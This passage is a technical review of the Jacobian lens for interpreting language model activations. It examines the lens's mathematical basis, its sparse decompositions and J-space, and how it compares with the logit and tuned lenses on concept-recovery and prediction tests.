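as long as $f(x)p(x)$ vanishes at infinity. For a standard normal distribution $p'(x)=-x\,p(x)$, so the right-hand side is $\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]$, the least-squares slope. In many dimensions the same steps give $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=W^*$ for any normal distribution with an invertible covariance. This is Stein's lemma. It requires $f$ to be differentiable and not to grow too fast, but $f$ need not be close to linear.

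Two errors remain in practice. A straight line cannot follow a curve, so even $W^*$ leaves some of the output unexplained. And if the activations are not normally distributed, the average Jacobian differs from $W^*$. Yan and colleagues give the difference exactly:

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big],$$

where $r(h)$ is the gap between the gradient of the log density and what that gradient would be for a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The two errors are independent of each other. For $x^3$ with normal $x$, the slopes agree, but the best line leaves 6 of the output's variance of 15 unexplained. With $x=\pm1$ the best line leaves nothing unexplained, but the slopes differ by 2.

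Yan and colleagues compute the total error by adding the unexplained squared error to the squared size of the slope difference $\Delta$. This sum is the correct prediction error only if the activations have been rescaled so that $\Sigma$ is the identity. In general, the second term should be $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta\Sigma\Delta^\top)$, which gives slope errors more weight along directions where activations vary a lot.

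Ostrow and colleagues object to the normality assumption because transformer activations have heavy tails, and a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The exact formula above covers such cases, so the objection applies to the claim that the gap is small.

Even with normal activations, the average derivative can differ from the least-squares slope, because the theorem treats the output as a function of one activation, while a final-layer vector also depends on activations at other positions. Suppose the output copies $z$, an activation elsewhere in the text, and that $x$ and $z$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Changing $x$ does not affect the output, so the average derivative is 0, but the least-squares slope is 0.8 because $x$ predicts $z$. Gurnee and colleagues emphasize this distinction between causation and correlation when they compare their lens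 with the tuned lens.

Yan and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the source layer approaches the target, and they use this to explain why the lens fails in early layers. The explanation is plausible, but the trend only weakly supports the theory, since almost any approximation improves when it spans fewer layers.

Prediction is a harder test for the lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each lens matches Sonnet 4.5's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. The test isn't decisive, because the J-lens has no constant term and also targets later positions, but it doesn't support treating the J-lens as a near-optimal predictor. Gurnee and colleagues consider the result favourable, since they want the lens to show the concepts in use and not an early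 guess at the output.

### Short horizons and sparse concepts

The second half of Yan and colleagues' work examines the few pairs of positions that dominate the average. The total squared size of the Jacobians falls with depth, while the largest pairs make up a growing share of it. They plotted the 400 largest pairs in each layer, about 13 percent of the total, and saw the two groups described earlier.

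They associate pairs whose source and target positions are very close together with predictions of the next token or so ("short horizons"), and pairs that involve a few special positions with "sparse concepts". The short-horizon pairs become more prominent in later layers.

To test the split, they fitted lenses on 200 Wikitext examples using only selected pairs, and evaluated them on six tasks with known intermediate concepts. The first score counts the consecutive layers, going back from the last, in which the lens's top token is the text's next token. The second is called a recall rate, but its formula counts the layer and position combinations where the concept is among the top ten tokens.

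| Pairs used in the average | Layers showing the next token | Concept score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Largest 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Largest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Source and target the same | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Source and target different | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the largest 20 percent raised the concept score by 18 percent overall but lowered it slightly on multi-step factual questions, from 16.58 to 16.35. A higher count can also mean that the same concepts stay visible in more places, without the lens finding any new ones.

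The last two rows are evidence against a clean division of labour. A lens built only from each position's effect on itself keeps 91 percent of the full lens's concept score, whereas it would be expected to lose most concepts if they depended on the special positions. Removing each position's effect on itself from the full lens lowers both scores.

### Directions that survive the average

Size alone does not determine what an average keeps, because large effects can cancel. In "A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens", Ostrow and colleagues separate size from agreement. Let $K_{c,\tau}v$ be the response, $\tau$ tokens later in context $c$, to a unit step along direction $v$, and let $G_c$ be the average of $K_{c,\tau}$ over lags. Then

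$$\|Jv\| = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}_{a}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_cv\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}}_{\rho_\tau}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_cG_cv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_cv\|}}_{\rho_c}.$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average length of the response. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging over later positions. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. In the $gx$ example, $a$ and $\rho_\tau$ are 1 and $\rho_c$ is 0.

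The equation holds for any network, because the denominators cancel. Ostrow and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that each context's Jacobian is the sum of a shared part and a context-specific part no larger than the shared one, and that the context-specific responses to the same input overlap little between contexts. If the overlap is at most a fraction $\eta$, the average of the context-specific parts is at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times the size of the shared part, or 20 percent when $\eta=0.04$. The strongest directions of the lens then stay close to those of the shared part, provided that the shared part's singular values are far enough apart.

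Lens vectors are mixtures of these directions. If $J$ has singular values $\sigma_i$, input directions $v_i$ and output directions $u_i$, the lens vector for token $q$ is

$$J^\top w_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot w_q)\,v_i.$$

A direction contributes more to a word's lens vector if its effect remains after averaging over contexts and points along the word's row of the unembedding matrix.

Whether the lens keeps a direction doesn't depend on how much the activations vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two directions, one with a constant effect and one whose effect changes sign between contexts and from token to token. The lens keeps only the first, whether it accounts for 1 percent or 99 percent of the activations' variance. They connect this to the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that sparse sums of lens vectors capture at most 10 percent of activation variance. The theory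 is consistent with that figure but doesn't predict it, because it allows any other figure too.

The experiments use an artificial task in which three hidden states move around rings and the tokens reveal them only some of the time. The best possible predictor for this task is known exactly, and a formula gives its lens weights. If a state persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9 and tokens reveal it 20 percent of the time, a static state gets a weight of 2.31. A state that moves to the opposite side of the ring at every step gets 0.38, although it is just as predictable.

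Ostrow and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on the task and varied one factor at a time. When the states differed in persistence, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. When they differed in speed, the order was correct in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The theory also predicted the persistence at which two states should swap ranks, and the values measured in the transformers differed from the predictions by up to about 0.07.

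The test of context coherence was noisier. Every token also carried a visible "key", which determined whether the next token showed a state correctly or reversed, so the task closely resembles the $gx$ example. For a state reversed half the time, the ideal predictor's context coherence is 0, but the transformers' was much higher, possibly because a network can combine $g$ and $x$ early and store the product in a separate direction. After that, the direction has the same effect in every context, so averaging no longer cancels it.

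These are small models on an easy task, as the paper acknowledges, and it is unclear how far the preference for steady effects carries over to language models. In the Qwen3-8B results above, a lens that ignored all later positions kept most of its concept score. At least on those tasks, a concept seems able to appear without an effect that persists over many tokens.

### Averaging before or after normalization

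The lens averages changes in the final-layer vector $z$, before the model normalizes it. Averaging changes in the logits would give a different result. Du and colleagues write out the chain rule: the derivative of the logits is $W_U\,N(z)\,K$, where $K$ is the Jacobian of the final-layer vector and $N(z)$ is the derivative of the normalization step. For RMS normalization, which divides a vector by the root mean square $\rho$ of its coordinates and multiplies the result by learned gains $\Gamma$,

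$$N(z) = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\Gamma\left(I - \frac{zz^\top}{\|z\|^2}\right),$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. $N(z)$ varies with the context, so the average of $N(z)K$ is not a fixed matrix times the average of $K$.

Dividing by $\rho$ changes how much each context counts. Suppose a step moves $z$ by 10 units in a context where $\rho=10$, and by 1 unit in another where $\rho=0.5$, both times at right angles to $z$. Before the division, the first context supplies 10 of the 11 units being averaged. Afterward, the effects are 1 and 2, so the second context counts for more. The term in parentheses removes any change along $z$, which affects only the vector's length and not the logits. The averaged Jacobian still includes such changes.

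The readout applies normalization to $J_\ell h$ rather than to the real final-layer vector. The division in this step leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, but the gains $\Gamma$ can alter it. For RMS normalization without a bias, the exact direction for a word is therefore $J_\ell^\top\Gamma w_q$. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which adapts the lens to a family of recurrent models called Mamba, specifies the same direction. Du and colleagues treat $J_\ell h$ as a stand-in for the final-layer vector, not a reconstruction of it, and use only the order of the scores.

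### Exact maps for a single prompt

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) avoids averaging by building a linear map for a single prompt. Many of a transformer's nonlinear steps multiply a linear quantity by a factor that depends on the input. Golden fixes these factors (the divisor in normalization, the gates in the MLPs and the attention weights) at their values for that prompt, then differentiates the output with respect to the input embeddings. Multiplying the resulting "detached" Jacobian by the input embeddings reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce it.

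If we write $x^3$ as $x^2\cdot x$ and treat the factor $x^2$ as a constant, the detached slope at $x=2$ is 4, and $4\times2=8$ is the exact output. The ordinary derivative is 12, and $12\times2=24$ is three times the output. However, the ordinary derivative better predicts how the output changes with the input. Moving $x$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by about 1.26; the ordinary derivative predicts 1.2 and the detached slope predicts 0.4. A map that reproduces one output exactly can therefore predict the effect of an intervention poorly, and Golden notes that the map holds only at the input for which it was computed.

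The detached map also gives no fixed dictionary. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that the map's strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B decode to words such as "most", the model's next token, and its input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". The matrices change with the prompt, so there is no single "spider" direction to look for across a thousand texts. Averaging the detached maps would give one, but the result would no longer be exact. For the cube with standard normal $x$, the average detached slope is 1, which turns an input of 2 into 2 instead of 8. A compromise is to average within clusters of similar activations, which gives a separate dictionary for each cluster.

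## More readout directions than dimensions

Because the J-lens averages over contexts, the lens vectors of a layer form a fixed dictionary for describing activations. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more vectors than the space has dimensions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 lens vectors at every layer, while the residual stream of a mid-sized model might have 4,096 dimensions.

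According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens vectors of a layer typically span the full residual stream. Not every overcomplete set does, since its vectors could all lie in one plane, for example. When the lens vectors do span the space, every activation is an exact weighted sum of them, but so is any list of 4,096 random numbers. We therefore learn nothing about the model from the fact that an activation can be written this way.

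The weights aren't unique either. With 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, there are 95,904 independent ways to change the weights without changing the sum.

Lens vectors can span the space without covering it evenly, and how evenly they cover it changes a lot with depth. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, a small fraction of the dimensions captures most of the variance across lens vectors, so some directions can be reached only by combining vectors with large weights that almost cancel. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$ span the plane, but producing $(0,1)$ requires 100 times the second minus 100 times the first. About 38 percent of the way through the model, the lens vectors spread out to cover most of the residual stream.

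Forbidding negative weights rules out such cancellations, but it may not rule out much else. For example, three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other can reach every point of the plane with nonnegative weights. A useful restriction also has to limit the number of vectors.

### Three inventories of one activation

Take a toy residual stream with two dimensions and three tokens, whose lens vectors all have length 1:

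$$v_1=(1,0)\ \text{"France"},\qquad v_2=(0,1)\ \text{"capital"},\qquad v_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)\ \text{"Paris"}.$$

Let the activation be $h=(2,1)$. The ordinary readout ranks the tokens by their dot products with $h$, which are 2.12 for "Paris", 2 for "France" and 1 for "capital". It computes each score independently of the other tokens. "Paris" ranks first because its vector overlaps with both of the others, and it would rank first even if the model had built $h$ from only the "France" and "capital" vectors.

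To check for a single concept, one token's score is enough. Cosine similarity is often better than the dot product because it doesn't depend on the length of the lens vector or the activation. For "capital" it is 0.45. To decide whether that counts as present, the researcher has to set a threshold using cases where the answer is known.

Sparse decomposition approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few lens vectors, with no negative weights. Gurnee and colleagues use it when they need a discrete list of active concepts, and they report that the list is typically less redundant than the top of the ranking. Once the sum includes the vector for "spider", the vector for "spiders" counts only for the part of the activation that is still unexplained.

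They find the decomposition with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm. In outline, its nonnegative form works as follows:

1. Set all weights to zero and set the remainder equal to the activation.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every lens vector, and select the vector with the largest positive result. (The vectors should have equal length, or long ones have an advantage.)
3. Adjust the weights of all the selected vectors together, in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, and let no weight fall below zero.
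4. Subtract the new weighted sum from the activation to get the new remainder. Return to step 2 until the selection contains $k$ vectors.

On the toy activation, the algorithm selects "Paris" first and gives it a weight of 2.12. That leaves a remainder of $(0.5,-0.5)$, whose dot products are 0.5 with "France", −0.5 with "capital" and 0 with "Paris", so "France" comes next. If the algorithm now refits both weights completely, it arrives at

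$$h = v_1+\sqrt2\,v_3,$$

which is exact. With only one gradient step after each selection, it would stop at $0.5v_1+2.12v_3$ and miss by $(0,-0.5)$. More steps on the same pair close the gap. A related algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, always does the complete refit, which costs more.

But $h=2v_1+v_2$ is exact too. It also uses two vectors, and its weights are also positive. The remaining pair, "capital" and "Paris", would need a weight of −1 on "capital", so the ban on negative weights does eliminate one candidate. If all three vectors are allowed, there are infinitely many exact answers:

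$$h=(2-t)\,v_1+(1-t)\,v_2+\sqrt2\,t\,v_3,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

One of the two sparse answers implies that the model has already retrieved "Paris", while the other implies that it holds a country and a question about it but has not yet worked out the answer. The greedy algorithm returns "Paris" in both cases, because a vector lying between two components can match their sum better than either component does. Anyone who uses a decomposition to find the layer where a concept first appears can therefore pick a layer that is too early.

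Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they used sparse decompositions to trace how Sonnet 4.5 solves "(4+17)*2+7=", the algorithm sometimes selected a near miss while a concept was still forming, then selected the concept itself a few layers later. In their diagram, the entry for the intermediate value 21 also includes "twent", "26" and "29". Grouping these tokens makes the diagram readable, but the grouping is a human judgment, not an output of the decomposition.

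A sparse decomposition is unique under some conditions. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, uses compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to explain how superposition can avoid interference. A standard result in that field concerns dictionaries of unit vectors in which no two have a cosine larger than $\mu$ in absolute value. If an activation is a sum of fewer than $(1+1/\mu)/2$ of these vectors, no other sum uses as few. For 25 vectors, $\mu$ would have to be below about 0.02, and the lens vectors for "spider" and "spiders" almost certainly overlap far more than that. This is a worst-case condition, and recovery often succeeds when it isn't met, but the result doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition for a dictionary full of synonyms and word fragments.

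### The J-space as a union of cones

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space of a layer as the set of all sums of $k$ lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients, where $k$ is small and fixed in advance. The nonnegative multiples of one vector form a ray from the origin. Two vectors give the wedge between two rays, and $k$ vectors give a $k$-dimensional cone. Each choice of $k$ tokens has its own cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this union, and the remainder is the activation minus that point.

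With $k=1$, the toy J-space consists of three rays. The activation $(2,1)$ is on none of them. The nearest point is $(1.5,1.5)$ on the "Paris" ray, and it accounts for 90 percent of the activation's squared length. With $k=2$, the cone between "France" and "capital" fills the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, so the activation is inside the J-space and has no remainder.

The J-space is a union of cones, not a subspace. The sum of two of its points can need $2k$ lens vectors and so may fall outside it, and no single matrix projects activations onto it. In the model, the lens vectors use the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with the brain, where their theory predicts a dedicated population of workspace neurons.

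The paper's formal definition doesn't quite match its text. The formula reads

$$\mathcal F=\bigcup_{|S|=k}\mathrm{span}\{v_i : i\in S\},$$

and a span allows negative weights, while the sentence around it describes cones of nonnegative sums. In the toy example with $k=1$, the point $(-1,0)$ lies on the line through "France", so the formula puts it fully inside the J-space. According to the text, its nearest point is the origin, and its J-space component is zero. With $k=2$, the formula gives the entire plane. To match the text, the formula should read

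$$\mathcal F_+=\bigcup_{|S|=k}\Big\{\sum_{i\in S}a_i v_i : a_i\ge 0\Big\},$$

and the orthogonal projection that the paper uses to measure distance should become a nonnegative least-squares fit. The same appendix later lists positive coefficients as a possible refinement. Since the decompositions in the experiments already use nonnegative weights, the mismatch probably doesn't affect the reported results, but someone who implements the formula literally will get components at least as large as the definition with cones would give.

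Finding the nearest point exactly is infeasible because there are about $10^{100}$ ways to choose 25 tokens from 100,000, each with its own cone. Gradient pursuit finds a good point that may not be the best one, so the true J-space component for a given $k$ is at least as close to the activation as the reported one.

The remainder can still contain lens content. In the toy example with $k=1$, it is $(0.5,-0.5)$, which has a dot product of 0.5 with "France". In experiments that compare the causal effects of the component and the remainder, the remainder may therefore retain part of a concept that the component is supposed to hold.

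The formal definition has a further purpose, which is to compare J-spaces made with different Jacobians or vocabularies. If $d_{\mathcal F}(x)$ is the distance from activation $x$ to the J-space $\mathcal F$, the difference between two J-spaces is

$$\Delta(\mathcal F,\mathcal G)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\big[(d_{\mathcal F}(x)-d_{\mathcal G}(x))^2\big]},$$

averaged over activations that the model really produces. A one-sided version counts only the activations that $\mathcal G$ approximates worse than $\mathcal F$ does, so it tests whether $\mathcal G$ approximately contains $\mathcal F$. Both measures are blind to words. A dictionary with only "France" and "capital" and a dictionary with only "France" and "Paris" each reproduce $(2,1)$ exactly when $k=2$. Their difference at that activation is zero, although a reader would get two different lists of concepts.

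### The choice of k

Gurnee and colleagues call the sparsity level $k$ somewhat arbitrary and usually keep it at 25 or below. The value varies with the experiment:

| Vector | $k$ | How the tokens are selected | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation, before an ablation | 10 | most strongly active | not given |
| Average activation for a named concept, minus a baseline | 16 | gradient pursuit | median of 6–7% |
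| Probe for an intermediate concept | 25 | gradient pursuit | roughly 10–15% |
| Activation, to measure capacity | median occupancy, about 25 | gradient pursuit | at most 10% above random directions |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because they describe different kinds of vector and only the last subtracts what random directions would explain. A larger $k$ can raise the best achievable share and never lowers it, so a percentage means little without its $k$. The choice of $k$ can also affect the model's behaviour. In one of the ablation experiments, removing more than ten directions tended to make the model's responses incoherent.

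### How many vectors are active

To estimate how many lens vectors an activation contains, Gurnee and colleagues add vectors one at a time and measure how much each improves the reconstruction, then do the same with random directions as a control. The occupancy is the number of vectors at which the next lens vector helps less than the next random direction. In Sonnet 4.5 it is near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau with a median of about 25, although it varies with the context. At that number, the lens vectors explain at most 10 percent more of the activations' variance than the random directions do.

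By a rough calculation, if 100,000 random directions are drawn in 4,096 dimensions, the 25 that best match a given vector account for about 8 percent of its squared length by chance. If only 25 random directions were drawn, they would account for less than 1 percent. A fair control set therefore has to be as large as the vocabulary, so that the algorithm has as many directions to choose from.

The 10 percent is a share of the variance, not the fraction of the model's thinking that the lens captures. As in the two-direction example of Ostrow and colleagues, a direction's effect on later outputs need not match its share of the variance, so the J-space component can have a large causal effect despite its small share.

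The share also depends on which directions the dictionary contains. Gurnee and colleagues built another lens whose entries are free-form phrases instead of single tokens. In Haiku 4.5, its phrases explained 31 percent of the variance on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 10 percent, because it comes from a different model and from activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. But it gives reason to doubt that 10 percent is a fixed property of language models.

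Sparse autoencoder features address the same question without $k$ or gradient pursuit. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the lens and measured the excess kurtosis of the resulting scores, which is about zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. A feature for numerical limits and ranges had a value of 20.9, with "limits", "Limit" and "lím" among its top tokens. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop had a value of 0.3 and top tokens unrelated to its apparent meaning. The share of features above the kurtosis cut-off peaked at about 15 percent, excluding those that simply promote the next word. This supports the claim that most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space, though the percentage depends on the cut-off and on how well the autoencoder's features match the model's own.

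### Word lists

Occupancy counts vectors. To get closer to counting concepts, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words separated by commas and applied the lens at each comma. A word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any of the workspace layers, the band from about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth where readouts name abstract concepts. (This 25 is a cut-off in the ranked readout and has nothing to do with the occupancy estimate.)

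When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any comma. That number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. At a single layer, 79 percent of the way through the model, only one or two were present.

The difference between six and two comes from pooling across layers. The band contains 14 of the sampled layers, so a word has 14 chances to reach the top 25. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and random rankings, only about 0.3 of the 80 words would be expected to qualify, so chance can't explain the six. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model gains capacity by keeping different concepts at different layers. But six is a total over many layers, and they found no single activation that held that many of the words.

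When all the words in a list came from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words in that family were in the readout within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When colours followed eight animals, colour words took over the readout after a single colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next block.

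Gurnee and colleagues interpret the long lists of animals as the model's representation of a single category, spread over the lens vectors of its members. The lists can hardly be a record of words that were not in the model's input.

### Active vectors are not a count of concepts

In the toy example, the number of active vectors can also be higher or lower than the number of concepts. Suppose the model represents a single concept along $(1,1)$, but the vocabulary contains only "France" and "capital". The decomposition then needs two vectors for one concept. Now suppose the model represents two separate concepts, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in equal amounts, and the vocabulary includes "Paris". The greedy algorithm then reconstructs both concepts with one vector.

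There are reasons to expect both errors in practice. One idea often appears as several spellings, inflections or translations. "Prompt injection" takes up two entries, "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to recognize that they belong together. Conversely, a concept that no single token expresses may not appear at all, or may appear only faintly across many tokens.

Dehaene and Naccache make a similar objection to the figure of 25, which is well above the three or four items usually given for human working memory. They suspect that extracting concepts as output tokens inflates the number, since many of the tokens are redundant or describe facets of one object or scene. They estimate the content at one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. Those estimates come from the word lists above, so they are not an independent measurement. The number of ideas might also differ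 in a proof or a conversation, since a list of unrelated nouns is an unusual text.

### Checks on a decomposition

A greedy algorithm makes the same first ten selections whether it stops at 10 or at 25, so agreement on those tokens is automatic and doesn't show that an analysis is robust to the choice of $k$. The weights, the variance share and the outcome of any intervention that uses the component can change with $k$, so these are the results to compare when repeating the analysis with other values, ideally including some well above 25.

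Testing the list of tokens itself requires a different solver. Gurnee and colleagues mention orthogonal matching pursuit and a penalty on the sum of the weights as ways to approximate distances to the J-space. Agreement between solvers would show that the list is stable, but not that it is correct. In the toy example, the penalty also favours the solution with "Paris", because its weights add up to 2.41, compared with 3 for the alternative. A stricter test is to construct activations from known lens vectors, add a realistic remainder, and count how often the solver recovers those vectors.

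One can test for synonyms by deleting a selected token from the dictionary and running the decomposition again. If "spiders" or "arachnid" replaces "spider" with almost the same error, only the word has changed and the concept is stable. If "web" does so instead, the decomposition gives little reason to prefer the animal to the web. Tokens that replace each other in this way should count as one in any estimate of capacity.

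Random dictionaries should match the lens vectors in more than number. If activations and lens vectors are both concentrated in the same few dimensions, the lens vectors will explain activations better than evenly scattered random directions, whatever words the vectors stand for. Gurnee and colleagues use stricter controls elsewhere in the paper. To find attention heads that relay lens content, they compare the lens vectors with a randomly rotated copy, which preserves the angles between them. For the autoencoder features, they use random directions with a matched covariance. Random directions with the same covariance as the lens vectors would preserve their concentration in particular dimensions, which a rotation destroys. If these directions explained activations as well as the lens vectors do, the occupancy of 25 would reflect where the lens vectors are concentrated rather than which words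 they stand for.

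## Recovering intermediate concepts known in advance

Readers can easily find meaning in a list of words after the fact, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on prompts whose intermediate concept they knew beforehand. On the spider prompt, for example, a lens passes if its list includes "spider". They assembled six sets of prompts in which the intermediate concept does not appear in the text, differs from the model's answer and is a single token in the vocabulary. They applied the lens at one chosen position per prompt.

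A concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ tokens of the readout at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. Each lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

The area depends only on the best rank $r$ that each concept reaches at any layer. If the curve runs up to $k=K$, a concept counts from $k=r$ onward, so it contributes

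$$1-\frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

when $r$ is at most $K$, and nothing otherwise. With $K=100$, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a rank of 2 contributes 0.85, a rank of 10 contributes 0.5 and a rank of 100 contributes 0. Moving a concept from tenth place to first therefore improves the score as much as moving it from hundredth place to tenth.

| Prompt set | Hidden step | J-lens against logit lens | Tuned lens |
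| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multihop | a fact needed to reach another fact | modestly better | behind both |
| Association | a concept the text suggests but doesn't name | modestly better | almost nothing recovered |
| Multilingual | a concept behind an answer in another language | substantially better | behind both |
| Order of operations | an intermediate value in a calculation | substantially better | behind both |
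| Poetry | a rhyme word planned for the next line | substantially better | almost nothing recovered |
| Typo | the word behind a misspelling | substantially better | behind both |

The tuned lens does worst on the two sets where the next token carries little information. The readout position is a period in the association prompts and a line break in the poetry prompts, so a lens that favours next-token predictions lists little of interest there.

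### One prompt through three lenses

On one multihop prompt, the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens's top token is "color" in the early workspace layers, then "Mars" and finally "red" in later layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (layer numbers are percentages of depth) its top tokens are fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward.

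In some layers, "Mars" appears further down the tuned lens's list, so the tuned lens can still get partial credit at larger values of $k$.

Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, then outputs the most likely word of that kind. Alternatively, the model may already have computed "red" by layer 38, in a form that only the tuned lens can decode. Asking about a blue planet would help distinguish these explanations. If the tuned lens still gave "red" at the early layers, it would be predicting the word from the type of question.

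The Mars prompt is one of six chosen to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so these examples don't show how common the weaknesses are. The difference between the lenses also varies among the six. On a prompt asking for a Chinese antonym, the J-lens and the logit lens both show "opposite" and then "big" or "large", and the J-lens merely adds "Chinese" one layer earlier. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in keyboard characters, the logit lens gives mostly noise until the final layers, while the J-lens gives a coherent series of concepts. The face is also an example in the *jacobian-lens* README. At the "^" that stands for the nose, the J-lens lists "nose" in the middle layers.

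### The best predictor and the worst

The lenses rank differently when the task is to predict Sonnet 4.5's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens, which is trained on exactly that target, does best, and the J-lens usually does worst.

In the early layers, however, the tuned lens's advantage comes almost entirely from its constant vector $b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed this vector, the KL divergence between the tuned lens's readouts and the logit lens's fell to nearly zero. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it adds roughly a fixed preference for certain words. A lens can therefore predict better without extracting anything more from the activation.

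The J-lens does badly on the prediction test partly because the prediction and recovery tests give high scores to different readouts. On the Mars prompt, ranking "Mars" first in the middle layers is a mistake in the prediction test but a success in the recovery test.

I don't think either result counts against a lens used for its own purpose. The recovery test excludes the model's answer by design, which puts a lens built to predict that answer at a disadvantage. But the J-lens's poor predictions aren't evidence that it does something useful, since noise would also predict badly. That evidence has to come from recovery and interventions.

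The J-lens sometimes predicts the model's output better than the logit lens, the other untrained lens. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens matched 10.7 percent of the time and the logit lens 2.7 percent. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9b, the rates were 11 to 14 percent for the J-lens and 6 to 8 percent for the logit lens. In the middle layers of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well or better. The conflict with the Sonnet 4.5 result may come from differences between the models or between the measures, since KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account and not just the top token.

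### Agreement by depth

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on ordinary text, measuring the cosine similarity of their vectors for the same token and the similarity of their readouts. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, no two lenses agree on a top token, as one would expect if none of them gives meaningful readouts there. The logit and tuned lenses still have similar vectors, with a cosine of about 0.9, because the vector comparison leaves out the tuned lens's constant. The J-lens vectors are nearly at right angles to both.

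Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine between the J-lens and logit lens vectors climbs from near zero to about 0.7, but their top tokens rarely match. A cosine of 0.7 leaves half of a vector's squared length unshared, which is enough to completely change how the tokens are ranked. Layers 38 to 58 are also where the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. From about layer 62 to layer 92, the logit lens begins to show useful intermediate concepts too, and its readouts converge toward the J-lens's, while the tuned lens's remain different from both. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the predicted next token.

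Pass@k hides most of this because a hit at any layer counts. If the J-lens finds "Mars" at layer 45 and the logit lens finds it at layer 75, both get full credit. The score can therefore understate the J-lens's advantage for someone who wants to know at which layer a concept appears.

J-lens variants that use only the effect on the current token scored just slightly better than the logit lens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, attributes the rest of the J-lens's advantage to effects on later tokens (in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited). He adds that the scores probably miss these variants' benefit in earlier layers, since the same concepts are often still present in later layers, where the logit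 lens works well. On Qwen3-8B, however, Yan and colleagues' same-position lens kept most of the full lens's concept score, so later tokens may matter less on some models or with other scores.

### What would count as chance

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 25 sampled layers, a lens that ranked words at random would place a given concept in the top ten of at least one layer only about 0.25 percent of the time. But real readouts tend to contain words related to the prompt, and a related word can be correct by luck.

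On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, *JLence* found "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy" in the middle layers along with the correct "Paris" and "France". When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the J-lens showed "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These readouts would also have counted as successes if the intermediate concept had been "Italy" or 41.

The best control is therefore a set of wrong concepts from the same category that are about as frequent in ordinary text. On the Mars prompt, one would score "Venus" and "Saturn" at the same position, over the same layers and by the same rule as "Mars". The score for "Mars" minus the average score for the wrong planets would measure how much the lens reveals about Mars in particular, beyond the topic of planets.

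Frequency has to match because a token's frequency alone can raise its rank. In a test of next-token prediction, for example, *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* kept only the largest 1 percent of entries in the averaged Jacobian, and the J-lens then appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts its top token was always one of the same nine generic tokens, and its top-five lists contained only filler such as commas and spaces.

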